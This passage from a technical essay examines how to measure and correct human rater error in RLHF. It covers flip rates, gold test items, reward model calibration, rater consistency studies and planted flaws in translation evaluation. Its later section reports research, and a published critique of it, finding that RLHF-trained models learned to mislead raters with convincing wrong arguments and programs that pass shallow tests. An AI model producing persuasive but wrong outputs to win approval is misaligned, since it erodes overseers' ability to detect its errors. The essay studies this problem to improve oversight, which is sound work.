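Recent methods mostly weight feedback without an answer key. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's confusion matrix from disagreements, much as Dawid and Skene did, and gives consistent labels more influence on the model. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by whether they give the same answer when asked again, or when the wording or order changes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights training examples instead of raters. Gold items can also catch errors that a rater makes consistently, such as always picking the longer answer, which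 consistency checks miss.

### When raters do worse on the real work

The correction assumes that raters make errors on target items as often as they do on generated ones. Suppose they are wrong on 5% of timetable questions but flip 25% of their labels on real conversations. If careful raters would prefer A 80% of the time, the observed preference is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. Correcting with the measured 5% gives (0.65 − 0.05)/0.9, or 67%. The score gap rises from 0.62 to 0.69, when it should be 1.39. The correction restores only about a tenth of the gap lost to errors, but the developer may believe the problem is solved.

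Overestimating the error rate can do more damage than underestimating it. If raters flip only 5% of target labels but 25% of labels on harder gold items, correcting with the 25% rate turns an observed preference of 77% into 104%. No finite score gap fits a preference above 100%, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until it is stopped.

If the assumed flip rate is too high, the correction can produce an impossible result, which lets the developer see that the rate is wrong. For example, if 92% of the labels for a group of similar pairs favour the same answer, the flip rate for those pairs cannot exceed 8%, apart from chance variation. The developer gets no such sign when the assumed rate is too low, because 65% of labels favouring one answer could come from careful raters who disagree or from careless raters who would otherwise agree. A developer can still repeat the correction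 with several plausible rates and check whether the resulting chatbot changes.

There are good reasons to expect error rates measured on gold items to differ from those on the real work. Raters may recognise the gold items, or give them to a chatbot that is better at solving timetables than at judging advice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether the same person labels differently as working conditions change. If so, a rate measured on a quiet morning may not apply to the last hour of a long shift. Mixing gold items evenly into the work accounts for the time of day, but not for differences between the gold items and the real ones.

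### Errors that cluster on certain pairs

Correcting with an average error rate can fail even when that average is right for the target items. Suppose every pair has an answer that any careful rater would choose. On 80% of pairs the choice is easy, and raters get it wrong 2% of the time. On the other 20%, one answer is persuasive but wrong, and 60% of raters choose it. The average error rate is 13.6%, so the correction multiplies every distance from a 50/50 split by 1.37. On the easy pairs, this raises the share of raters who chose correctly from 98% to an impossible 116%. On the persuasive pairs, it lowers that share from 40% to 36%, so the reward model ends up further from the truth than it would without the correction.

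Using a flip rate of 60% for the persuasive pairs would have corrected their labels. Their preference is 10 points below 50%, and dividing that deficit by 1 − 2(0.6) = −0.2 gives a 50-point surplus, or a corrected preference of 100%. But the developer would have to know which pairs are the persuasive ones.

Close pairs cause a milder problem. If careful raters would split 60 to 40 and the actual raters flip 35% of their labels, the observed split is 53 to 47. Correcting with an average error rate of 20% gives 55 to 45, which is better but still too close to even.

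Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely replaced the single flip rate with many. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites proofs by Im and Li (2025) that moderate error need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. It also cites a method by Afzali and colleagues (2025) for errors that depend on the content, and notes that when raters say how much better an answer is, they can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong, which a flip rate does not capture.

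Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *CleanRM*, that a single error rate for all items is too crude. They took ratings of single answers from three public datasets, treated them as correct, and flipped some with a probability that varied from item to item. They left 5% untouched as clean labels. A small network then estimated each item's flip rates by making the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on items with similar text. They used R² to measure how well each reward model predicted the original ratings, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average.

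| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A flip rate for each item | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate helped on all three datasets, but using separate rates helped much more. Applying the separate rates to the predictions instead of the penalties lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.232, so the unbiased penalty did better there despite its awkward property.

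However, the errors were artificial, and the clean labels came from the same datasets as the other labels. Generated items would be a poor substitute for those clean labels. If every generated item were a timetable, the clean item most similar to a condolence letter would still be a timetable, and its error rate would be a poor guide to the letter's. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns more generally that estimated flip rates are a brittle basis for correcting reward models, because they are hard to identify in such varied data.

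*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses no clean labels. It gives each comparison its own reliability, from 1 for a faithful label to 0 for a reversed one, with 0.5 for a tie. This creates as many unknowns as labels, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of the minority that do not fit with them. If most raters fall for persuasive answers, it may lower the weight of the correct labels.

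### Correcting away honest disagreement

Flip-rate correction treats any disagreement that random errors could explain as error. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% a thorough one, with no mistakes. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% will correct the split to 83 to 17. One who counts every minority vote as an error will estimate the flip rate at 30% and correct the split to 100 to 0. That developer then trains the reward model as if every rater preferred the short answer, although 30% prefer the thorough one.

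Pan and colleagues illustrate variable error with two examples. In one, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one of the replies wrongly changes the time to 2 PM. In the other, one reply offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. They accept that both of these replies are appropriate, but they still model one as truly preferred, so raters who value the other count as a source of noise.

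Generated items have the advantage that their questions have right answers, so differences in taste alone do not raise the measured error rate. If the raters in the example were wrong on 5% of gold items, the correction would change the 70/30 split only slightly, to 72/28. Even this small change would be unjustified if the raters had made no errors on the target items.

Weighting people's votes by their accuracy is riskier because it can also favor some people's tastes. If the people who like thorough answers are also better at checking timetables, getting 95% right while others get 80%, their votes count for more than twice as much on matters of taste too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separating the variation that comes from inconsistent answers from the variation between people who consistently prefer different things. A developer could then reduce the weight of the inconsistent answers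 and keep the lasting differences.

When raters score answers instead of choosing between them, some apparent disagreement is only a difference in how they use the scale. One person may give most answers an 8, while another may never go above 6. *PEBS* (2026) points out that ignoring this fits the reward model to an average rater who matches no actual person. It estimates a scale adjustment for each rater and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group. This preserves each rater's ranking of the answers, so unlike flip-rate correction, it cannot erase a minority preference.

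### Checking the reward model's own probabilities

A reward model's scores imply a probability for every pair. The usual measure of how accurate these probabilities are is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions with similar probabilities, compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

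Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 generated pairs. On 600 pairs, it gives its preferred answer a probability of about 70% and is right 65% of the time. On the other 400, it gives 95% and is right 80% of the time. The differences are 5 and 15 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 points. The difference is larger on the pairs where the model is more confident, and a developer would be more inclined to trust it on those pairs.

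A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful model, so the developer should also check accuracy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model that gives the same probability every time has zero calibration error if that probability equals its average accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline model had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%, while the best new model had 90.9% and 5.2%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate, but the relationship was imperfect.

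Correcting a reward model's probabilities can be simple. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a benchmark to fit two numbers, one that scales the score gaps and one that shifts them, and got a calibration error below 3% on the other half. A generator could supply thousands of pairs for such a fit. But the two halves of a benchmark resemble each other, and a model whose probabilities are accurate on timetables may still be overconfident about medical advice.

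The developer also has to decide whether the reward model's probability should describe what raters will choose or which answer is correct. A model trained on uncorrected labels from raters who are wrong 20% of the time may always favour the right answer on easy generated items but give it a probability of only 80%. This is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the raters' choices, but 20 points too low as a probability that the answer is correct. A successful flip-rate correction would bring it close to 100%, making it more accurate about the right answer but less accurate about what raters will choose. The developer can test both on generated items, because the raters' choices and the answer key are available for the same pairs.

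### Experiments with known rewards

Researchers have compared human labels with computed answers since the start of modern preference training. Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose games and simulated robots partly because these tasks have a built-in score, so a program could label each pair of clips by comparing their scores. The researchers could then see how much worse human labels were.

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed labels to equally efficient. They were better on one task, because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that stayed upright. In the Atari games, a set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of computed labels 40% smaller. By the formula for the loss caused by flipped labels, a flip rate of about 11% would account for this, although inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace of work may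 also have contributed.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, measured human raters' mistakes directly and found error rates of 5% to 10%. They then added random mistakes to computed labels. At rates similar to the human raters', these mistakes had little effect in most of the nine games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

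In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels did clearly worse than computed ones in three games, and random mistakes were only part of the reason. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the program learned to do very little. A flip rate can't describe these errors, because the raters were teaching a different goal. Ibarz and colleagues could detect this only because they knew the real score.

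Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, came closest to auditing raters with generated items. They described each person by a rationality coefficient, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A person with a coefficient of zero chooses at random, and one with a high coefficient nearly always picks the better option. The coefficient suits errors that become rarer as the score gap widens, whereas a flip rate is the same for every pair. The researchers estimated the coefficient from people's feedback on a known goal in a small grid world, then used the estimate to interpret their feedback on an unknown goal.

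In simulations, the measured coefficient worked better than the usual default of 1, especially when people were unreliable. In a study with seven people, it helped when they steered with slippery controls but made little difference when they compared two routes, because their comparisons were already nearly perfect.

In the simulations, whether a measured coefficient carried over to a new goal depended on the person's bias. The estimate was similar across goals for simulated people who thought too little about the future, but it varied for those who were too optimistic, and using it for them was no better than using the default. Ghosal and colleagues found it safer to underestimate people's rationality than to overestimate it, but they were learning from only a few answers at a time, and assuming more error kept them from drawing strong conclusions from so little data. With plentiful labels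 and the unbiased penalty, assuming too much error exaggerates the scores.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* has since extended this line of work to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. For rater error in language models, tests like those of Pan and colleagues have replaced the game experiments because they vary the error from item to item. These tests still rely on computed labels, which leave out factors such as fatigue, distraction and misunderstood instructions, according to *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues. That paper cites an early language-model project in which researchers and freelancers agreed on only 38% of sentiment judgments and 46% of summaries. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset of the tasks, so much of their disagreement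 with the freelancers may not have been error.

Perfect labels would not solve everything either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller ones on its choices. The large model labelled every pair without error by its own standard. Even so, as they selected answers more and more strongly for the small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest small-model score, the large model's score followed

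R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Correcting for rater error cannot remove this decline, which happens without any rater error, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons made it less severe.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updates this result with a law that includes the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and it still fit when noise was added. This law is more useful to a developer who has measured an error rate, because flipping labels has much the same effect as using a smaller dataset. At a flip rate of 20%, 100,000 comparisons are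 roughly as informative as 36,000 clean ones.

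## The argument from test items to open-ended judgments

Suppose a rater gets 95% of the invented timetables right. The developer wants to trust the same rater with open-ended judgments, such as whether a chatbot flattered a user or whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, took a foolish risk. These questions have no answer key, so the developer needs an argument for trusting the rater's judgments, and what the developer has to show depends on why there is no key.

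### Four reasons an answer key can be missing

Some questions have a true answer that is hard to find. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of whether an agent harmed anyone while working through a long series of steps. The evidence may be deep in the logs, or outside them in the inbox of a customer whose refund the agent cancelled. A rater is reliable on such questions if their verdicts usually match what a thorough investigation would find. The rater has an error rate in the ordinary sense, and a developer could estimate it by paying experts to investigate some of the cases.

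In other cases the truth will only be known later. For example, two agents each propose a repair to a company's payment software, and a rater has to say which is more likely to last six months. Until the outcome is known, a reliable rater is one whose confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the repairs they consider 70% likely to last do last. One failed repair does not show that the rater judged badly, since about three in ten repairs with that rating should fail.

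Other answers depend on a contested value. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, someone asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and got a neutral reply. One reader may find that reply balanced and another evasive, and no further fact would settle the disagreement. A reliable rater understands the reply and applies the same standard across cases. If the developer has a written policy on public figures, which is itself a choice, the rater can also be right or wrong about whether the reply follows it.

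Finally, some raters have no preference until they are asked for one. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person in PRISM who rated the same exchange three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The rater had no settled opinion for any of these scores to match. A reliable rater would say that they have no preference, if the form allows it.

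One question can combine several of these. Whether a chatbot misled a user depends partly on facts that may be hidden and partly on how much a chatbot may omit before its answer is misleading. An error rate on timetables could at best predict how often the rater gets the facts wrong, not whether the rater applies a consistent standard to omissions.

### The four premises

The inference from a good test score to trustworthy open-ended judgments needs four premises:

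1. The test score reflects a stable trait of the rater.
2. Open-ended judgment draws on the same trait.
3. Raters work in the same way on both kinds of item.
4. Errors on open-ended items are mostly individual and not shared.

Each premise can be partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose the test score correlates at 0.8 with the trait, the trait correlates at 0.5 with accuracy on open-ended items, and score and accuracy are related only through the trait. Score and accuracy then correlate at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If raters are right on 70% of these items on average, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, a rater who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should be right on about 73% of them.

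If raters use a stable trait in the same way on test items and open-ended items, those who score high on the test items will tend to judge open-ended items better than those who score low. They may still judge poorly, because the best raters in a group can all make the same mistake. To conclude that they judge well, the developer also needs their errors to be mostly individual, so that combining several raters' labels removes them.

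### What a puzzle score is made of

The "trait" in these premises has at least four parts, which a logic puzzle measures very unequally. Effort is how carefully the rater reads and checks. Comprehension is whether they understand the instructions and the material. Skill is the ability to work out the answer, including any knowledge needed. Values determine what the rater considers a good answer.

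| Part | What a logic puzzle measures | What open-ended work also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Care with a short text | Care with long conversations and logs |
| Comprehension | Understanding of explicit rules | A sense of tone, hints and what the user wants |
| Skill | Deduction from stated facts | Subject knowledge, and noticing what is missing |
| Values | Almost nothing | A view of how to weigh honesty, kindness and caution |

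Measuring raters' effort is useful on its own. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far chatbots defer to users' beliefs, also had people rate some of the same material. The raters completed 71% of the annotations in less time than it would take to read the text at 250 words a minute, and only 45% of raters passed both attention checks. Generated items would catch many raters who rush or don't pay attention.

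A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because effort and comprehension are necessary for good judgment but not sufficient. Suppose 20 of 100 raters barely read the items. These 20 judge open-ended items badly, and 18 of them fail the test. Of the 80 who do read, 76 pass and four fail, and half of those who pass and half of those who fail are good judges. Before the test, a rater has a 40% chance of being a good judge. Only two of the 22 who fail are good judges, so failing lowers the chance to 9%. Passing raises it only to 49%, since 38 of the 78 who pass are good judges.

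The imbalance depends on the puzzles being easy. Someone who gets a puzzle about a train trip with one change wrong probably didn't read it. If the trip has six changes, they may just be poor at puzzles and could still be an excellent judge of a condolence letter. A developer who wants to use a test to exclude people should therefore rely on the easy items.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows how little passing attention checks can reveal about an annotator's judgment. The researchers hired people to say whether German TikTok comments mentioned immigrants and, if so, whether the portrayal was negative. One annotator passed the checks but agreed with the others about negative portrayal hardly more often than expected by chance (an average kappa of 0.13). The researchers excluded this person, who may have been a poor judge or may have had a different idea of what counts as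 negative. In the pilot, all six annotators agreed that one comment mentioned immigrants, so they had evidently understood its subject, but they split four to two on whether it was negative.

### Stable raters and unstable preferences

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) provide the best evidence that raters' accuracy stays about the same over time. For up to nine months, they followed Mechanical Turk workers who described photographs, wrote questions about them or checked other workers' answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy in describing photographs was 97.9% at the start and 96.6% at the end. A worker's results on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

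The same researchers varied the pass mark in an experiment with 1,134 workers. People above it kept working at their usual standard, and people below it tended to leave. This is some evidence against the worry that raters ease off until they are just above the pass mark, at least for simple work.

However, the prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because most long-term workers were close to the average. On the checking task, their final accuracies had a standard deviation of four points, so guessing the average for everyone would typically have been wrong by only about three points. The workers also repeated one kind of task, with answers that anyone could check against a photograph. They might have been much less stable when judging whether a reply was too cold.

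Ghafouri and colleagues found considerable instability in judgments of that kind. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in a sixth of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request that used other technical terms.

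These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items. These raters would probably have passed a test made of unambiguous items.

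Raters may not notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain some of their choices. For four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page that asked for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, the person did not object. One participant had chosen the better of two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

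However, the page showed only one reply, so participants had to spot the switch from memory, and some of their explanations fitted the reply they had originally chosen. The results may reflect poor memory of a text they had just read more than weak preferences.

A defender of test scores can answer that clear preferences are much steadier than close ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their choices after three days. They were more consistent on choices they had marked "much better" than on those they had marked "slightly better", and the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test their models.

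But developers should not ignore the close calls. In another of Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps made a reward model change its preference on 40% of new pairs. Reversing the same number of labels on the clearest pairs changed its preference on only 23%. The labels that raters give least consistently may therefore affect the reward model most.

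### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval and put off any advice.

Suppose a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance that they choose the more sympathetic reply by δ. The overall preference for that reply then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the rise is three points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47 and gives the sympathetic reply a score advantage of 0.12. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove the shift.

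Shared conditions would also make raters less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters count as only about 50 independent votes under the same formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all of these numbers as illustrations, and they do not claim to have direct evidence of the effect in people who compare chatbot replies. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Nobody has shown that such strain changes which replies raters prefer. The most direct of their five predictions is that the preference for approving replies grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that only the companies hold.

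Hata and colleagues found that workers' accuracy stayed steady, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a person could describe photographs just as accurately while their taste in replies changed. Generated items would probably miss the effect, since a question about a timetable has no sympathetic answer. A developer could look for the effect by showing raters some of the same open-ended items at the start and end of a shift.

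### Different abilities for different items

Puzzles and open-ended items probably draw on some of the same abilities. To judge whether an agent followed its instructions, a rater has to read closely, keep several conditions in mind and notice when two statements conflict. Solving a puzzle about a train timetable with changes requires the same skills. Many open-ended items also depend on facts, and a rater who gets the facts wrong is unlikely to judge the rest of the item well.

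An annotator who is consistent on objective questions can still be inconsistent on subjective ones. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), Italian and German annotators marked errors in descriptions of on-screen action for blind viewers, and the researchers measured how consistently each person marked the same material twice. The kappa between a person's two sets of marks was between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical or clumsy language, but 0.04, hardly better than chance, for gaps in context.

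The annotators were much more consistent when they rated overall quality, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80, even though that is also an open-ended judgment. Perhaps overall impressions are more stable than judgments about one vaguely defined fault. The study had very few annotators, and consistent ratings can still be wrong, but the result suggests that open-ended judgments differ too much from one another for a single conclusion to cover them all.

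Developers can also increase the overlap by making test items more like the work. For example, a program could simulate an office assistant that has a spending limit and a list of people it may email, generate a long log of its actions, and record whether it broke a rule. Judging this log requires many more of the skills needed to review real agents than judging a timetable does. It would still not test whether the rater would object to a purchase within the limit that no sensible employee would make. Experiments are needed to measure how much a closer match improves predictions, since resemblance alone doesn't show that it does.

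### Working differently on the real items

A rater may have the right abilities but not use them. The main argument for assuming that raters treat gold items the same as the rest of their work is that they have no reason to do otherwise if the items look exactly alike.

But even a well-disguised generated item differs from an open-ended one, because the rater can finish it. A rater who finds the false departure time knows the answer and can stop. When judging whether a chatbot was kind enough to a grieving user, raters never reach a definite answer, so they have to decide when they have thought about it enough, and may fall back on something easy to see, such as the length of the reply.

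A puzzle about trains may also not show how a rater's attitude to AI affects their judgments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI model had suggested, in a task with objectively right answers. People with more negative attitudes to AI changed more of the suggestions, including some correct ones, but they were more accurate overall because people who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, so lack of effort was probably not the main cause. A rater who trusts AI could therefore do well on train puzzles and still judge a chatbot's answers too leniently.

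Unlike the other premises, this one can be tested on the target items without an answer key. A developer can compare how long a rater spends per hundred words on gold and target items, and whether they open the links in both. If a rater spends 60 seconds per hundred words on gold items and 15 on target items, the gold score does not measure their normal work. Equal times are weaker evidence that the premise holds, because a rater can spend the time enjoying an argument's style instead of checking it.

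### Mistakes that reviewers share

The claim that errors are mostly individual is plausible for much everyday rating. People misread sentences or lose focus at different times, so a second or third rater will often catch the mistake. Leike said in 2024 that people hired to look at replies from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether they were good. He also expected this to become harder as models took on more difficult tasks, and models have become far more capable since.

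In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe where the claim fails. They write about using AI agents to research how to make later AI systems safe. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For instance, people can say whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like.

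Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which they define as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". An example is judging how much a set of experiments shows about whether an AI system will behave honestly once people are using it. Experts can agree on such a judgment and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and consulting more physicists of the period would not have corrected the mistake. Experiments eventually did, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong judgment about a dangerous AI system may cause harm before anyone finds the error.

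Training on human approval can increase the share of errors that raters miss, because it removes the errors they notice and leaves the others. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 80 obvious errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. The raters miss 8 + 16, or 24 of the 100 errors. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, the next batch contains 8 obvious and 16 subtle errors. Raters who catch each type at the same rates as before now miss 0.8 + 12.8, or about 14 of the 24.

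The chatbot now makes 24 errors instead of 100, but the share of errors that the raters miss has risen from 24% to 57%. The raters' scores on timetables would have stayed the same. An error rate on open-ended work therefore depends on both the rater and the model, and it can go out of date whenever the developer retrains the model.

### An experiment on misleading raters, and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human raters. They used two tasks with answer keys so they could count the raters' mistakes. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after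 RLHF.

Most of the 35 people who judged arguments described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten who judged programs were students with experience of the programming language. All of them earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved an output when it was wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
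| Arguments, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF raised the raters' overall approval by 6 to 14 points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. A few gullible raters could not have caused this, because 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's outputs. Nor had the raters stopped trying, since they used the full three minutes on arguments both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

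The trained models argued for wrong answers more coherently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the few tests that raters wrote, and contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute what caused this. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the texts so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the text at all. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to write convincing answers, even though it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

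Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the general reward model, but supplied the full texts, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the full texts, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

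Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real judges often cannot check everything either. Chandna and colleagues point out that this explanation does not appear in the original paper. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two settings. They accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. How much ordinary RLHF does so is still unsettled.

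The human results matter for an audit whichever side is right about the training. People making the same effort approved wrong outputs from the later model about 20 percentage points more often than wrong outputs from the earlier one, and most of them got worse in the same direction. A developer who had measured these raters on the earlier model would have badly underestimated their errors on the later one. A score on puzzles that neither model wrote would not have revealed the increase.

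Raters might share fewer mistakes if they had more time, expert colleagues or an AI assistant that points out possible flaws, but the developer would still have to find out whether these measures work. Bowkis and colleagues point out a similar problem with training AI agents on easy tasks in the hope that they will also do well on hard ones. Developers can't measure whether this has worked unless they can judge the hard tasks. Likewise, they can't tell whether a rater who has passed an easy test also judges hard items well unless they can judge those items themselves.

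Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting with tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot. For example, a developer could ask raters to compare pieces of medical advice and have specialists supply the correct answers. This would expose mistakes that the raters share but the specialists don't make. Leike favours inserting a flaw into a realistic answer. The altered version is very probably worse than the original, however good the original was, so no expert has to judge the original.

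## Planted flaws in open-ended material

Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter for a tenant who wants to appeal against a rent increase. Nobody can establish whether the letter deserves 70 or 80 points out of 100, but if a developer deletes the sentence that gives the deadline for the appeal, almost everyone would agree that this makes the letter worse. The missing sentence is a planted flaw, a defect that someone deliberately puts into realistic material. The developer can show a rater both versions, some time apart, and check whether the rater gives the damaged one a lower mark.

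Leike favours this method, which is a compromise between a logic puzzle and an open-ended item. It resembles the altered business listings, except that nobody has to confirm that the original is correct.

### Damaged translations

The idea has been tested most fully in machine translation. The judges in the field's main annual competition were mostly researchers who had entered it, and they often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier judgments. *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether paid workers on Mechanical Turk could replace these judges.

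Raters saw one translation at a time, printed in black below a human translation in grey. They moved an unnumbered slider to show how far they agreed that the black text expressed the meaning of the grey text, and the researchers read the slider's position as a score from 0 to 100. Each task contained 100 translations.

| Number | Kind of translation |
|---|---|
| 70 | Outputs of the competing systems |
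| 10 | Human translations of the same sentences as 10 of those outputs |
| 10 | Damaged copies of another 10 outputs |
| 10 | Exact repeats of a further 10 outputs |

A program made each damaged copy by deleting consecutive words from a translation, and the number deleted depended on the translation's length. At least 40 other translations separated the two members of a pair, and raters could not go back to change a mark.

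| Words in the translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 3 |
| 9–15 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | One fifth, rounded down |

For example, "The minister said Tuesday the bridge will not reopen before the spring" has 12 words, so the program deletes four, which might leave "The minister said Tuesday the bridge the spring". Cuts of this size are hard to miss. A rater who marks the damaged copy down has evidently read it, but might not have noticed if only the word "not" had disappeared. In a separate task, raters judged how fluent each translation was without seeing the human version, and the program instead repeated two of the words elsewhere in the sentence.

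The exact repeats show how much a rater's marks vary when nothing has changed. For each rater, Graham and colleagues compared the drops in marks for damaged copies with the differences between repeats, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test ranks all the differences by size and gives the probability that the drops would rank so high by chance. Raters passed if this probability was below 0.05. A harsh rater could pass as easily as a lenient one, because the test compares raters only with themselves.

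### How many raters passed

Most raters failed the test on meaning. For translations from Spanish to English, 94 of 319 raters (about 30%) passed the test on meaning, and 54 of 102 (about 53%) passed the test on fluency. For translations from English to Spanish, 21 of 45 (about 47%) passed on meaning and 22 of 37 (about 59%) on fluency.

Low pay may be part of the reason. A task on meaning paid $0.90, and the raters who passed averaged 25.5 seconds per Spanish-to-English translation, so they earned less than $1.30 an hour. But Graham and colleagues report that paying $1 or more per task attracted more people whose work they could not use. They withheld payment only when answers were clearly automatic or extremely careless, because a rater can fail the test while doing their best.

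Many good raters probably did fail. In *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) examined data from a later competition that used the same test. They compared each rater's marks with the average marks of raters who had passed. About a third of the raters whose marks correlated with that average at more than 0.6 had failed, which Mathur and colleagues blame on the small number of pairs.

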